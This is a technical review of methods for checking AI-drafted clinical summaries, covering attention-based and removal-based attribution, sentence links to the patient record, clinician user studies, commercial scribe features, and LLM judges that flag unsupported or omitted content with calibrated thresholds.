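Leaving out the first token doesn't solve this. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) found further sinks at full stops, colons and line breaks, which are common in clinical notes. These sinks might affect ClinTrace, because Yan and colleagues add up the averaged weights within each source sentence before choosing one. A line such as "Allergies:" could gain weight from its colon, and long sentences have an advantage over short ones. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines sinks by the mismatch between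 the attention they receive and what they contribute. The display shows only the attention, so a reader can't identify sinks from it.

Even a display free of these problems would not reveal a misreading. The model could attend strongly to the right passage, "Known MS, valve area 1.2 cm²", and still write "History of multiple sclerosis", although MS here means mitral stenosis. An attention weight measures how much a head takes from a position, not how later layers interpret it.

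This error is easy to imagine because "MS" comes before the valve area in the record, and each token draws only on earlier ones. The numbers stored at "MS" therefore contain nothing about the valve area. To arrive at mitral stenosis, the model has to combine "MS" with the valve area at a later position, in the record or the draft. If it doesn't, the highlight on "MS" may look the same as it would if the model had identified the disease correctly.

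### Removing text and measuring the effect

A more direct way to find out whether a passage mattered is to take it away. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the passages that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies passages that support it. They measure the contribution of a passage s by how far the log-probability of the statement drops without it:

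drop = log P(statement | full record) − log P(statement | record without s)

Both probabilities are also conditional on the instructions and the draft so far. If "Started apixaban 5 mg twice daily" has a probability of 0.2 with the full record and 0.002 without the apixaban line, the log probability drops by log 100, or about 4.6. Removing the penicillin line might lower the probability only to 0.19, a drop of about 0.05 in log probability.

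This approach suits the MS error because removing "Known MS, valve area 1.2 cm²" would presumably make the model much less likely to write "multiple sclerosis", so the method would identify the misread line. A corroborative method might find nothing, because no passage supports that diagnosis.

The obvious drawback is cost. Removing one sentence at a time takes a run of the model for each, or about 580 runs for an average admission in the records that Lin and colleagues assembled. ContextCite needs fewer:

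1. Make at least 32 copies of the record, leaving out each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. Run the model on each copy to get the probability of the statement already in the draft.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts this probability, converted to log-odds, from which sentences were present. A penalty sets most of the sentences' coefficients to zero.
4. Use the coefficients as scores.

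The penalty helps because most statements depend on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. A single run can also give probabilities for every sentence in the draft, so a longer draft need not require more runs. But processing a long hospital record 32 times still takes a lot of computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes approximations that take less computation, such as using a smaller model, which makes the results less faithful.

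Repetition in the record is a problem here too. If two notes mention apixaban, removing either one may have little effect, so removing notes one at a time would identify neither as a source. ContextCite leaves out both in about a quarter of its runs, so it can detect their joint effect. With five mentions, it leaves out all of them in only one run in 32 on average, which makes their joint effect harder to detect.

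*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that a model can produce plausible text from what it learned in training, even without the source. If a record contains a normal chest X-ray result, removing that result might barely lower the probability of "Chest X-ray normal", because the phrase is common in discharge summaries. A small drop in probability is therefore weak evidence that a statement is unsupported.

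A more basic objection is that deleting text can produce an input unlike anything the model saw in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes calling an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes to the input and the model has been trained to handle such changes. The kind of change can also greatly affect the result. In *ICE* (2026), attention in Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% on one test of faithfulness when the researchers deleted words, but 42.6% when they filled the gaps with other text. That test used a classification task, but it is a good reason not to treat deletion as an infallible standard.

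Hospitals that reach a model through an API may not get the probabilities that ContextCite needs. They can instead remove passages, have the model write again, and use a second model to judge whether the new text still implies the original statement. They can also study an open model in place of the closed one, but the resulting explanation could be convincing and still be wrong about why the closed model wrote the draft. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that the median agreement between models on the effects of removing text was only 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. For every pair of models, agreement on the effects of removing sentences was lower than agreement on predictions.

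### Attention compared with removal

Several teams have compared attention with removal on text that models wrote themselves. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did so in the ContextCite experiments, which included summaries of news articles. They averaged attention over all layers and heads, as ClinTrace does. Averaged attention identified influential sentences nearly as well as ContextCite with Llama-3-8B, but it did poorly with Phi-3-mini. A hospital would therefore need to test averaged attention on its own model before relying on it.

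Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, looked for the useful signal in individual heads. They give each head h its own coefficient θₕ:

score of passage s = Σₕ θₕ × (attention from head h to s)

Plain averaging is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal. In one example, a model answers a question about field goals in American football. One head attends to the three distances in the answer, while two others attend to unrelated parts of the text. Averaging over all heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

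The AT2 method learns the coefficients from removal experiments. Training on 2,000 examples with 32 removals each takes about 64,000 model runs, but developers only have to do it once per model. Scoring a new statement then takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the software didn't store the attention weights and has to recompute them. AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite's approach with many removals, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did badly. Training on general-purpose examples worked about as well as training on the task itself.

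Attention weights do contain information about what influenced a statement, at least in small models, but averaging the weights can hide it. AT2 is only as faithful as the removal experiments it learns from. The tests covered news and general questions, so a developer of a clinical tool would need to repeat them on patient records, which are longer and more repetitive.

Newer methods have done better than attention in removal tests, though usually in experiments run by their inventors. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method that traces contributions backwards through Llama-3.1-8B outperformed last-layer attention, averaged attention and attention rollout, which combines the weights across layers. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) examines indirect influence, where a passage affects one generated sentence, which then affects the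 next. Tracing these chains improved all five underlying methods, with better results in all 40 tests on two sets of questions. This could matter for clinical drafts, where an early mistake about a diagnosis may shape the plan.

Researchers have not settled how to score such comparisons. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show that an existing measure can favour methods that give high scores to more words, because more of the text is then kept during the test. When they held the expected amount of kept text constant, no method was consistently best at finding words sufficient to preserve the output.

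### Building the link into the model

Byron Wallace, a co-author of *Attention is not Explanation*, later worked on a summariser that ties words to sources by design. Ramprasad, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Summarizing Evidence from Clinical Trials*, describe a system that retrieves five trial reports and extracts four aspects from them: the patients, the treatments, the outcomes and the main findings. For each aspect, a decoder with its own final layers reads only the text on that aspect and gives a probability for every possible next word. The system mixes the four:

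P(word) = z₁P₁(word) + z₂P₂(word) + z₃P₃(word) + z₄P₄(word)

The shares z add up to one and change with each word. If the findings have a share of 0.9 and their decoder gives "effective" a probability of 0.5, they contribute 0.45 to the word's final probability. When a reader clicks on "effective", the interface shows the findings that contributed to it.

The design does not prevent the model from misreading its sources. One summary wrongly presented chloroquine as effective against COVID-19. Ramprasad and colleagues found the error by following the links, then chose a template for the opposite conclusion and let the model fill in the rest. The links are also fairly coarse, since they lead first to one of four aspects. Each decoder presumably sees the words already written, so one aspect can still influence another indirectly. The team demonstrated the system on cases investigated by one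 of its members, a doctor, and did not run a user study.

A version for patient records could have separate decoders for imaging, medication and allergies. If the record had no imaging, "Chest X-ray normal" would lead to an empty box or unrelated text, and either would be a useful warning.

### What clinicians prefer

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 clinicians to compare four kinds of explanation. About 78% were nurses and three were doctors, all recruited through the freelance platform Upwork. The explanations concerned a network that reads intensive-care admission notes and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. Each participant saw one example of each kind:

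- LIME changes or removes words, observes how the prediction responds, and highlights the words that seem to matter.
- The attention display highlighted the 30% of words with the highest weights.
- Similar-patient retrieval showed three past patients whose outcome matched the prediction.
- For the free-text rationales, GPT-4 gave three reasons for the predicted outcome and three against it.

Fifteen participants ranked the rationales first, 12 chose LIME, and nobody chose attention. Participants found the rationales the easiest to understand and the most reasonable, and 18 said the rationales increased their confidence. Twenty-one participants complained that the attention highlights had little to do with the outcome, and some objected to highlights on words such as "of" and "with".

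The preferences are not evidence of faithfulness, and the preferred explanations may even be the less faithful ones. GPT-4 wrote the rationales without access to the workings of the network that made the prediction, so it could give good medical reasons for expecting a patient to die but could describe the network's actual reasons only by luck. The highlights on "of" and "with", by contrast, may have accurately displayed the network's weights. There is more reason to consider LIME faithful than either, because it at least tests how the prediction changes when the input changes.

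The prediction network was also weak. Its accuracy was 87.9%, lower than the 89.6% it would have scored by predicting survival for everyone in the test set. Clinicians can evidently find an explanation reasonable even when the model behind it predicts poorly. Hou and Wang screened out examples with obvious errors, so the survey doesn't show how participants would have reacted to a bad rationale. Preferences might also differ for summaries, where the reviewer needs to check a statement against the record and a fluent argument for it could make that harder.

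### Finding text without explaining the model

An attention display can still be useful for finding text. A reviewer checking "Started apixaban 5 mg twice daily" wants to reach the line about apixaban quickly, even if the model relied on a copy of that line in another note. ClinTrace's high citation scores support this use, but they don't show that the cited passages influenced the model.

Developers should test how often the highlight lands on the passage a clinician needs to check the draft, including when the draft is wrong. They should label it "related passage" rather than "why the AI wrote this", because averaged attention can't reliably show why the model wrote a sentence. If the model misread "MS" in "Known MS, valve area 1.2 cm²", highlighting that line would still help a reviewer who read as far as the valve area, which points to mitral stenosis.

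## Links from each summary sentence to the patient record

A source link connects a sentence or phrase in the draft to the passage in the chart that should support it, so a reviewer can click to read the passage instead of searching for it. Developers can build these links without access to attention weights, because a link doesn't have to show why the model wrote the sentence.

### How software makes the links

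One way to create these links is to ask a language model for citations. The model can add a reference to each sentence as it writes, or it can match the finished draft to the record in response to a second prompt. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) used the second method with GPT-4 in *Traceable Text*. In one of their examples, the phrase "apart from an abnormal heart sound" links to "II/VI SEM at apex", a cardiologist's shorthand for a murmur. The phrases share no words, so a simple word search would have missed the connection.

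A model generates its citations just as it generates the rest of its text, so a citation can be plausible but wrong, as a diagnosis can. When Yan and colleagues asked two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to cite their own sources, the models' F1 scores were between 29 and 42 out of 100, while random citations scored 27 to 31. GPT-4 did much better in *Traceable Text*, where clinicians judged 81% of the links fully correct. GPT-4 is a much stronger model, but the marking was also more lenient, because the clinicians judged each link separately, whereas Yan and colleagues compared complete sets of sources.

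Another way is to finish the draft first, then link each of its sentences to the most similar source sentence. This works with any model, including one available only through an API, and the same texts always produce the same links.

Developers can also have the software record its sources as it drafts the summary. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, a model first extracted specified facts about heart failure from selected notes, such as each measurement of the heart's pumping function and its date. It then wrote a summary from these extracts, and the software listed the type and date of each source note at the bottom. The list reliably shows which notes were used, but the model can still misstate a fact when it rewrites the extracts. The eight physicians who tried the summaries valued the references. Some suggested showing each one when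 the reader hovers over the text, so that they would not have to scroll to the bottom every time.

### Cosine similarity

Software that matches sentences by similarity usually compares their embeddings. It treats two of these lists of numbers, a and b, as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The software computes a · b by multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results. |a| is the length of a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Two arrows have a similarity of 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

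Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the draft sentence "Started apixaban 5 mg twice daily" has the embedding (2, 1, 0), whose length is √5, or about 2.24.

| Source sentence | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban 5 mg twice daily started | (3, 1, 1) | 7 / (2.24 × 3.32) | 0.94 |
| Repeat potassium in one week | (1, 0, 2) | 2 / (2.24 × 2.24) | 0.40 |
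| Penicillin allergy, rash | (0, 1, 2) | 1 / (2.24 × 2.24) | 0.20 |

The software would link the draft sentence to the first line. Some line always scores highest, so even an invented statement gets a match. Developers therefore usually set a minimum score, below which the software treats the match as doubtful.

### The click-to-inspect interface

Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe a tool of this kind for digests of long records. It prepares the links as follows:

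1. Convert the notes to plain text and cut them at line breaks, bullets, dashes followed by a space, and runs of two or more spaces.
2. Cut the resulting pieces into sentences with a standard language-processing tool.
3. Compute an embedding for every source sentence and every draft sentence, using a public network called all-mpnet-base-v2.
4. Compare each draft sentence with all the sentences in the note it came from, and link it to the most similar one.
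5. Class the draft sentence as "verified" if the similarity is at least 0.70 and as "unverified" if it is lower.

When the reader clicks on a draft sentence, the note opens beside the summary, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it. The reader can also click on unverified sentences.

The summarising software bases each draft sentence on a single note and records which one, so the search in step 4 covers only that note. This makes a good match much more likely than searching the whole chart would.

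The early steps can cause trouble with clinical shorthand. A line such as "Penicillin - rash" would probably be split into "Penicillin" and "rash", and the link could then highlight the drug without the reaction. The software also leaves abbreviations as they are. The invented patient's record contains "Known MS, valve area 1.2 cm²", where MS means mitral stenosis. If the network associates MS with multiple sclerosis, the mistaken draft sentence "History of multiple sclerosis" could score higher than a correct one.

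The score measures resemblance, so "verified" is a poor label for it. Parambath and colleagues chose the 0.70 threshold during internal clinical review because it seemed to separate meaningful matches from weak ones, and they acknowledge that they did not formally validate it. They don't report how many false statements scored above 0.70 or how many true ones scored below. The label may not have influenced readers much, since participants praised the absence of permanent citation marks and confidence indicators. But a product that displayed "verified" prominently would encourage reviewers to skip the check that the link is meant to support.

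### Why similarity did badly in another test

Tests of ClinTrace, the attention-based method from Yan and colleagues, seem to show that an interface linking summary sentences to the patient record can't work. In those tests, links based on embeddings had F1 scores of 32 to 40, not far above the scores for random citations.

The choice of embeddings probably explains most of this, because the networks that produced them, unlike all-mpnet-base-v2, were not made for comparing sentences. When Yan and colleagues used a small sentence-comparing network to detect unsupported statements, it reached an AUROC of 0.70 on one model's drafts and 0.76 on the other's, so sentence embeddings do capture useful information in clinical text.

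The tasks also differ. Yan and colleagues required the complete set of sources. If three source sentences support a draft sentence and the software cites only one of them, precision is 100% but recall is 33%, so F1 is 50% and there is no exact match. A reviewer who clicks that link still reaches a relevant line, which is all that click-to-inspect is meant to provide.

Parambath and colleagues do not report how often a link in click-to-inspect led to the right sentence, so we cannot conclude that the links are accurate or compare them with the ClinTrace results. Clinicians could measure this with fairly little effort by marking a few hundred links on real notes as right or wrong.

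### What 46 clinicians thought of it

Parambath and colleagues tested the interface between November 2023 and January 2024 with 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians. In a video session of about 30 minutes, each participant thought aloud while reading summaries of invented patients. One of the two charts covered an emergency visit for an ankle injury, and the other covered several years of outpatient care.

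Participants then filled in the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire about how easy a product is to use. The mean score was 86.25 out of 100, above the typical average of about 68. When asked how likely they were to recommend the tool, 22 participants answered 9 or 10 and six answered 6 or less.

Clinicians evidently liked the interface, but the study can't show whether it helped them find errors, as Parambath and colleagues acknowledge. They planted no errors and didn't measure what share of errors participants caught or how long they took to check a statement. They had also refined the summaries beforehand using clinicians' feedback, so participants may have had few mistakes to find. Participants said that clicking was less work than following citations to whole documents, but they were relying on their memories of other tools because the study tested only one interface. Pulpo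 and Hartman work for the company Abstractive Health, which is another reason to want an independent test.

Participants wanted to look up statements that were important or unexpected, and several were glad not to have to check everything. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it can miss plausible errors. For example, a reviewer may never click the link for "Chest X-ray normal", however good the link is, because the statement is neither surprising nor obviously important.

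### An experiment that measured checking

Kambhamettu and colleagues measured whether links help readers deal with errors. Their links connect phrases instead of whole sentences. GPT-4 writes a summary, splits it into small claims and matches each claim to a passage in the note, with a separate prompt for each step. Claims appear in pale blue. When the reader hovers over a claim or its source passage, both turn a deeper blue.

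Phrase links are more useful than sentence links when a sentence is partly wrong. If a sentence gives the right drug but the wrong dose, a sentence link may lead to a line about the drug, while separate phrase links can lead to evidence on both the drug and the dose. An unhighlighted phrase can also be a warning that GPT-4 found no match for it in the note.

Doctors training in clinical informatics checked 159 links in summaries of ten notes. They judged 129 fully correct, 18 slightly inaccurate and 12 incorrect. One of the slightly inaccurate links connected "sore throat and cough" to "rhinopharyngitis", an illness that often but not always causes both. Most of the incorrect links came from hallucinations in the summary, which are the errors reviewers most need the links to help them find.

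A link can still expose a hallucination by leading the reader to the closest related text. In one example, the summary mentioned tests to monitor blood pressure. The linked note contained a request for new cholesterol values and described the blood pressure as stable, so a reader who followed the link could see the error at once.

For the reading experiment, Kambhamettu and colleagues recruited 21 people, 16 of them from a patient and family advisory council. The 20 who finished answered questions about medical notes and their summaries, half the time with links and half without. Some summaries contained real GPT-4 errors, and experts had checked the rest. Each question had five options, and participants had to select every correct one, so a random guess had about a 3% chance of being right. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages, with 40 answers in each condition.

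| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summaries with errors | 28 of 40 (70%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Mean time, summaries with errors | 1.8 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Correct answers, checked summaries | 36 of 40 (90%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

The difference for summaries with errors is very large for such a simple feature. Readers without links could have found the right answer in the note but usually didn't, and they were about as confident as those with links. For the checked summaries, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

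A clinician approving a draft would probably benefit less from links than the participants did, at least on notes this short. The questions directed participants to the part of the text that contained the error, whereas a clinician has to decide unprompted which statements to doubt. Clinicians also know more medicine than most patients and might catch more errors without links. But a typical source text in the project had only about 300 words, and links could be more valuable in a long hospital record, where searching without them would be much slower. The experiment gives good reason to expect that links help people resolve a doubt they already have, but much less evidence about whether links make people doubt the right sentences.

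Correcting the links by hand would be too slow for routine care. The experts in the project took 10 to 25 minutes to check one summary of about 150 words and its links.

A later system, *Attribution Gradients* (2025), shows readers an excerpt from a cited source, then lets them open the excerpt's own citations to reach the evidence behind it. In a laboratory study of AI answers about research papers, participants wrote substantially better revisions of AI-generated claims, with about as much effort as when using a chat tool. The same idea could suit patient records, where a progress note often repeats the result of a scan. One click would open the progress note and a second would open the scan report, so the reviewer could check whether the note had copied the result correctly.

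### Charts beside the draft

Some summary sentences draw on many entries in the patient record. "Blood pressure rose over the past month" may summarise dozens of readings, and a link to any one of them would not help much. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) put charts of such readings next to the text instead. Their editor is for reports that tell patients with chronic diseases how well they are keeping to their treatment.

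The model Qwen3-8B drafts each topic in a fixed order: what happened, why it matters and what to do next. The draft notes any missing data. The physician reads the whole report on one page, compares each section with the chart beside it, edits sentences in place, chooses a follow-up interval and approves the report. The software also labels each case as urgent, needing attention or stable. Under a fixed rule, a case is urgent if the patient has missed a critical task, such as daily blood pressure checks for someone with hypertension, regardless of the model's output.

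Three physicians reviewed 24 reports and answered 12 questions about them on a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 meant as good as writing the report by hand. The average rating was 4.86, and the physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They raised one minor concern and no serious ones.

| Question | Mean rating (5 = same as by hand) |
|---|---|
| Ease of finding information | 5.08 |
| Value of the charts | 4.96 |
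| Time and effort saved | 4.79 |
| Recommended interventions | 4.42 |

Zhang and colleagues treat the first of these ratings as strong support for pairing charts with text. That seems to overstate the result, because the 5.08 rating is barely above the baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.65. The physicians apparently found information about as easily as they would have without the tool.

Zhang and colleagues explain the lack of time savings with an "accountability paradox", in which physicians check everything, however accurate the draft is, because they are responsible for the report. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. The three physicians' average ratings for time saved ranged from 4.00 to 5.38, so another three might have given a different result. No one planted errors to test whether the charts helped physicians notice them. Charts seem most promising for claims about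 trends. They offer little help with advice on what to do next, the part of the drafts that physicians rated lowest.

### What products offer

Several products already have source links. According to Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*, clinicians using the company's ambient scribe can highlight any text in the note to see the matching part of the transcript, then play the original audio. The audio is useful because software also produces the transcript. If it transcribes a drug name incorrectly, the draft may match the transcript and both be wrong. But the feature can take a few clicks to reach. University of Oklahoma's *Abridge Ambient AI* instructs clinicians working in Epic to open a menu in the corner of the note, select "Linked Evidence" and wait for a separate viewer to launch.

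AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells HealthScribe, a service for companies that build their own scribes. HealthScribe returns every summary sentence with the identifiers of the transcript segments behind it, but those companies decide whether and how clinicians see these links. AWS and Abridge explain in their documentation how to use the links but give no figure for how often they are correct.

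Microsoft's *Review the transcript* describes a split view in Dragon Copilot, the company's scribe, that shows the note beside the transcript. Clinicians apparently have to find the matching passage themselves, and the mobile version has no split view. Transcripts of Spanish conversations appear as one block of text that does not separate the speakers, which makes it harder to check who reported a symptom.

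According to Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper*, Dragon Copilot can also summarize the evidence for each diagnosis, with references to both the transcript and the draft note. The references to the draft warrant some caution because the model wrote the draft too. If it wrote "multiple sclerosis" in the history section by mistake, that section is not independent evidence for the same diagnosis in the plan. The whitepaper lists automation bias as a concern and advises hospitals to give clinicians one-click access to the transcript.

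Tools that summarise the chart have to link to many documents instead of one conversation. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes summaries with references to the notes that discuss specific details. A reference to a whole note would still leave the reader to find the right line, a problem click-to-inspect is meant to solve. Epic reports that clinicians use its chart summary feature more than 16 million times a month, so the design of these references matters. The University of Pennsylvania's *Chart Hero* describes a chat tool within Epic that cites the data sources for its answers. The tool was still being tested in January 2026.

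### How links fail

Similarity is a poor test of whether the record supports a statement, because a false statement can closely resemble the true one. Kahl and colleagues reported a digest that changed severe aortic stenosis to moderate, a one-word error. Matching software would very likely link such a statement to the correct line and score the pair well above 0.70. A reader who compares the two gradings will catch the error, but one who sees only that a match exists may feel reassured.

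Negation causes the same problem. Suppose the invented patient's record said "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily stopped", with an embedding of (2, 1, 1). Its similarity to the draft's "Started apixaban 5 mg twice daily" would be 5 / (2.24 × 2.45), or about 0.91. These numbers are made up, but embeddings often place a statement close to its opposite because both concern the same subject in nearly the same words. This is a serious weakness for clinical drafts, where false negations are a common kind of hallucination. Changing the cut-off would not fix it, because many correct paraphrases score lower than a sentence with one reversed word.

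A single link is also not enough for a statement that combines several findings. Yan and colleagues give the example of a radiology draft that described fluid around the lungs as "stable or decreased". The findings were more specific, with less fluid on the right and no change on the left. A tool that shows only the best match might highlight the sentence about the right side, which appears to support the draft, and the reviewer would not learn that the draft had combined two different findings. Parambath and colleagues showed only one match to keep the page simple. Their participants found this sufficient, but the researchers had not tested them on a case where one match was too few.

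Basing each draft sentence on one note avoids some of these combinations, but the sentence may be out of date if it relies on an old note. Suppose a note from March records that the patient takes apixaban, and a note from May records that a doctor stopped it. A draft sentence based on the March note would link accurately to a line that fully supports it, even though the patient has since been taken off the drug. To catch this, the software would have to search later notes for contradictions as well as check the original note for support.

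The record itself may be wrong. Links alone cannot show this, but they may help someone who knows the correct information notice the mistake. One participant in the *Traceable Text* study found an error in their own medical note while reading it with links.

Omissions are the hardest case for source links because the reviewer has no sentence to click on. A physician in the evaluation by Kahl and colleagues noticed that a digest had left out an ongoing assessment for a kidney transplant, even though one of the summarised notes mentioned it. The digest could have had a correct link for every sentence and still left this out. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes an online discussion in which a rehabilitation clinician complained about an AI-written discharge summary that listed a patient's new drugs without giving the reasons for them. The summary did not explain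 the dose of an anticonvulsant or mention whether the patient had had a seizure. Links to the medication record would have confirmed the list of drugs without supplying the missing reasons.

*Traceable Text* has a feature that can help reviewers find omissions. Holding down a key highlights every source passage linked to the summary, and the unhighlighted text is roughly what the summary left out. This could work well on a 300-word note. But a good summary of a 580-sentence hospital admission omits most of the record, so the reviewer would face hundreds of unhighlighted sentences, and "Repeat potassium in one week" would look no different from the rest.

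## Flags for unsupported and missing content

A flag marks either a draft sentence that the record may not support or a source sentence that the draft may have wrongly left out. A source link helps only a reviewer who already doubts a draft sentence, whereas a flag could point the reviewer to "Repeat potassium in one week" among hundreds of other lines. In many recent tools, a second language model, called a judge, produces the flags by comparing the finished draft with the record.

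### What the judge scores

A judge can give each draft sentence a score for support, meaning how well the record backs it. Each source sentence gets two scores: importance, meaning whether it belongs in a summary at all, and coverage, meaning whether the draft includes its content. A source sentence with high importance and low coverage is a likely omission. For the invented patient, the source scores might look like this, on a scale from 0 to 1:

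| Source sentence | Importance | Coverage | Likely omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known MS, valve area 1.2 cm² | 1.0 | 0.5 | Partly |
| Apixaban 5 mg twice daily started | 1.0 | 1.0 | No |
| Penicillin allergy, rash | 0.9 | 1.0 | No |
| Repeat potassium in one week | 0.8 | 0.0 | Yes |

"Chest X-ray normal" should get a support score near 0, because the record has no X-ray. "History of multiple sclerosis" is harder to catch, because a judge that also misreads "MS" would give it full support. But the draft also leaves out the valve area, so a coverage flag on that source line could alert the reviewer to the misreading.

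LLM judges are bad at finding omissions if the prompt only tells them to look for problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight judge designs on pairs of visit notes, one clean and one flawed. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs when the flaw was added or altered content, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompt and combining several votes didn't help. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one did help, and detected omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. Scoring coverage one source sentence at a time splits up the task similarly.

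A judge can also be stricter than clinicians want. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that clinicians readily accept paraphrase and inference, while a judge told to require strict grounding may not. Such a judge would flag the diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy that a model added to the summary of a transfer call, though many clinicians would accept it. That flag still seems useful, because a reviewer should know that the diagnosis came from the model. But if a judge flagged every reasonable paraphrase, reviewers would soon stop paying attention to its flags.

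### Checking single facts with VeriFact

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system that checks a draft one statement at a time:

1. Split the draft into statements, which can be whole sentences or single claims.
2. Split the patient's notes in the same way and store the results as facts.
3. For each statement, retrieve up to 50 of the most relevant facts, with the date and type of the note they came from.
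4. Have a language model compare the statement with these facts, give a verdict and explain it.

VeriFact labels each claim "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed". "Not Supported" covers contradictions and partial support, while "Not Addressed" means that the record doesn't mention the claim's subject. In one example, a drafted hospital course attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock. VeriFact retrieved nursing notes showing that staff had intubated the patient for a procedure, and it marked the claim "Not Supported". A source link might have led the reviewer to one of the same notes, but the reviewer would have had to notice the different reason unaided.

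Chung and colleagues tested the system on two hospital courses for each of 100 patients, one written by a clinician and one by a Llama model. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) provides the final set of 13,070 statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and a majority vote or a discussion determined the correct verdict. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. At that rate, one clinician would need more than an hour to check a draft of 30 statements, which is a strong reason to automate some of this work.

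| Model-written drafts, split into | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the settled verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |

The best figure in the journal version is 93.2%, which *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) cites in its introduction.

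Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this fact-checking. The comparison favours VeriFact, though, because it was compared with the clinicians' majority verdict, which is steadier than any one person's, while clinicians were compared with each other. Suppose three clinicians choose between two verdicts, each judges 90% of statements correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Any two would agree on 82% of statements, but each would match the majority on 91%. VeriFact could therefore be about as good as one clinician, which would still be useful.

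A bigger problem is that these percentages mostly reflect statements that the record clearly supports. Average agreement fell to 31–34% when at least one of the three clinicians chose "Not Supported", and these are the statements that a flag is meant to find. If two clinicians give the same verdict and the third gives another, only one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement of about a third suggests that all three rarely chose "Not Supported" together.

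VeriFact can also miss the relevant fact in a long record. Its agreement with clinicians rose as it retrieved more facts and had not levelled off at 50, the most the team's hardware allowed. It treats the whole record as true, including old notes that clinicians have since corrected, and can't detect omissions.

Agreement was lower on clinician-written hospital courses, at about 79% even when "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed" counted as the same verdict. Those clinicians knew things that the available notes did not contain. A tool that repeated the check after a clinician edited a draft could flag the clinician's correct additions for the same reason.

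### How many errors a judge misses

Pakull and colleagues tested six open models as judges on German clinical text. One task was to find errors in letters to patients from a molecular tumour board, a group of specialists who advise on cancer treatment. The best set-up detected 90% of the major and critical errors that experts had marked, but it also raised many false alarms. The worst detected 13%, even though it used MedGemma, a model with medical training.

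The best results came from a version of Qwen3-235B that answers directly. With the same prompt, a version that reasons before answering was more precise but detected only 62% of the errors. Repeated runs of the same judge also disagreed on an average of 6.5% to 10.3% of items, depending on the model.

Results from combining several judges are mixed. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that a jury of models can reliably reproduce experts' judgements on whether a summary contains key facts. Pakull and colleagues found no consistent benefit from their panel, so developers would need to test a jury on their own task. Pakull and colleagues conclude that judges could help decide which texts experts look at first, but shouldn't replace the experts.

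A hospital that uses a judge this way has to decide how low a score must be to trigger a flag. A higher threshold catches more errors but also gives the reviewer more false alarms. Developers often use a default of 0.5 or pick the threshold that gives the best F1, but neither choice puts a limit on missed errors.

### Setting the threshold for unsupported statements

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, choose thresholds that keep missed errors below a target. The method leaves the draft as it is and works with any summarising model:

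1. GPT-5 labels a set of calibration documents offline. It marks which draft sentences the source supports, which source sentences are important and which of those the draft covers. A human-written summary of the same source guides the importance labels.
2. GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, judges every sentence five times for each score. An answer counts as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the score is the average.
3. The software compares the scores with the labels and sets the thresholds.
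4. For new documents, GPT-5-mini scores the sentences in the same way. The software puts red flags on draft sentences that may be unsupported and blue flags on source sentences that the draft may have omitted.

If the five answers for a draft sentence are "supported" twice, "partial" twice and "unsupported" once, its support score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 0.6. CARE flags the sentence if this score is at or below a threshold λ.

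To choose λ, the software counts the calibration documents in which at least one unsupported sentence escapes a flag. If there are k such documents among n, it takes the lowest λ that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α (alpha) is the target. With 99 calibration documents and a target of 15%, (k + 1) / 100 must be no more than 0.15, so at most 14 documents may contain an unflagged error. Some made-up counts show how the choice works:

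| λ | Documents with an unflagged error | (k + 1) / 100 | Within target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 0.22 | No |
| 0.6 | 16 | 0.17 | No |
| 0.7 | 13 | 0.14 | Yes |
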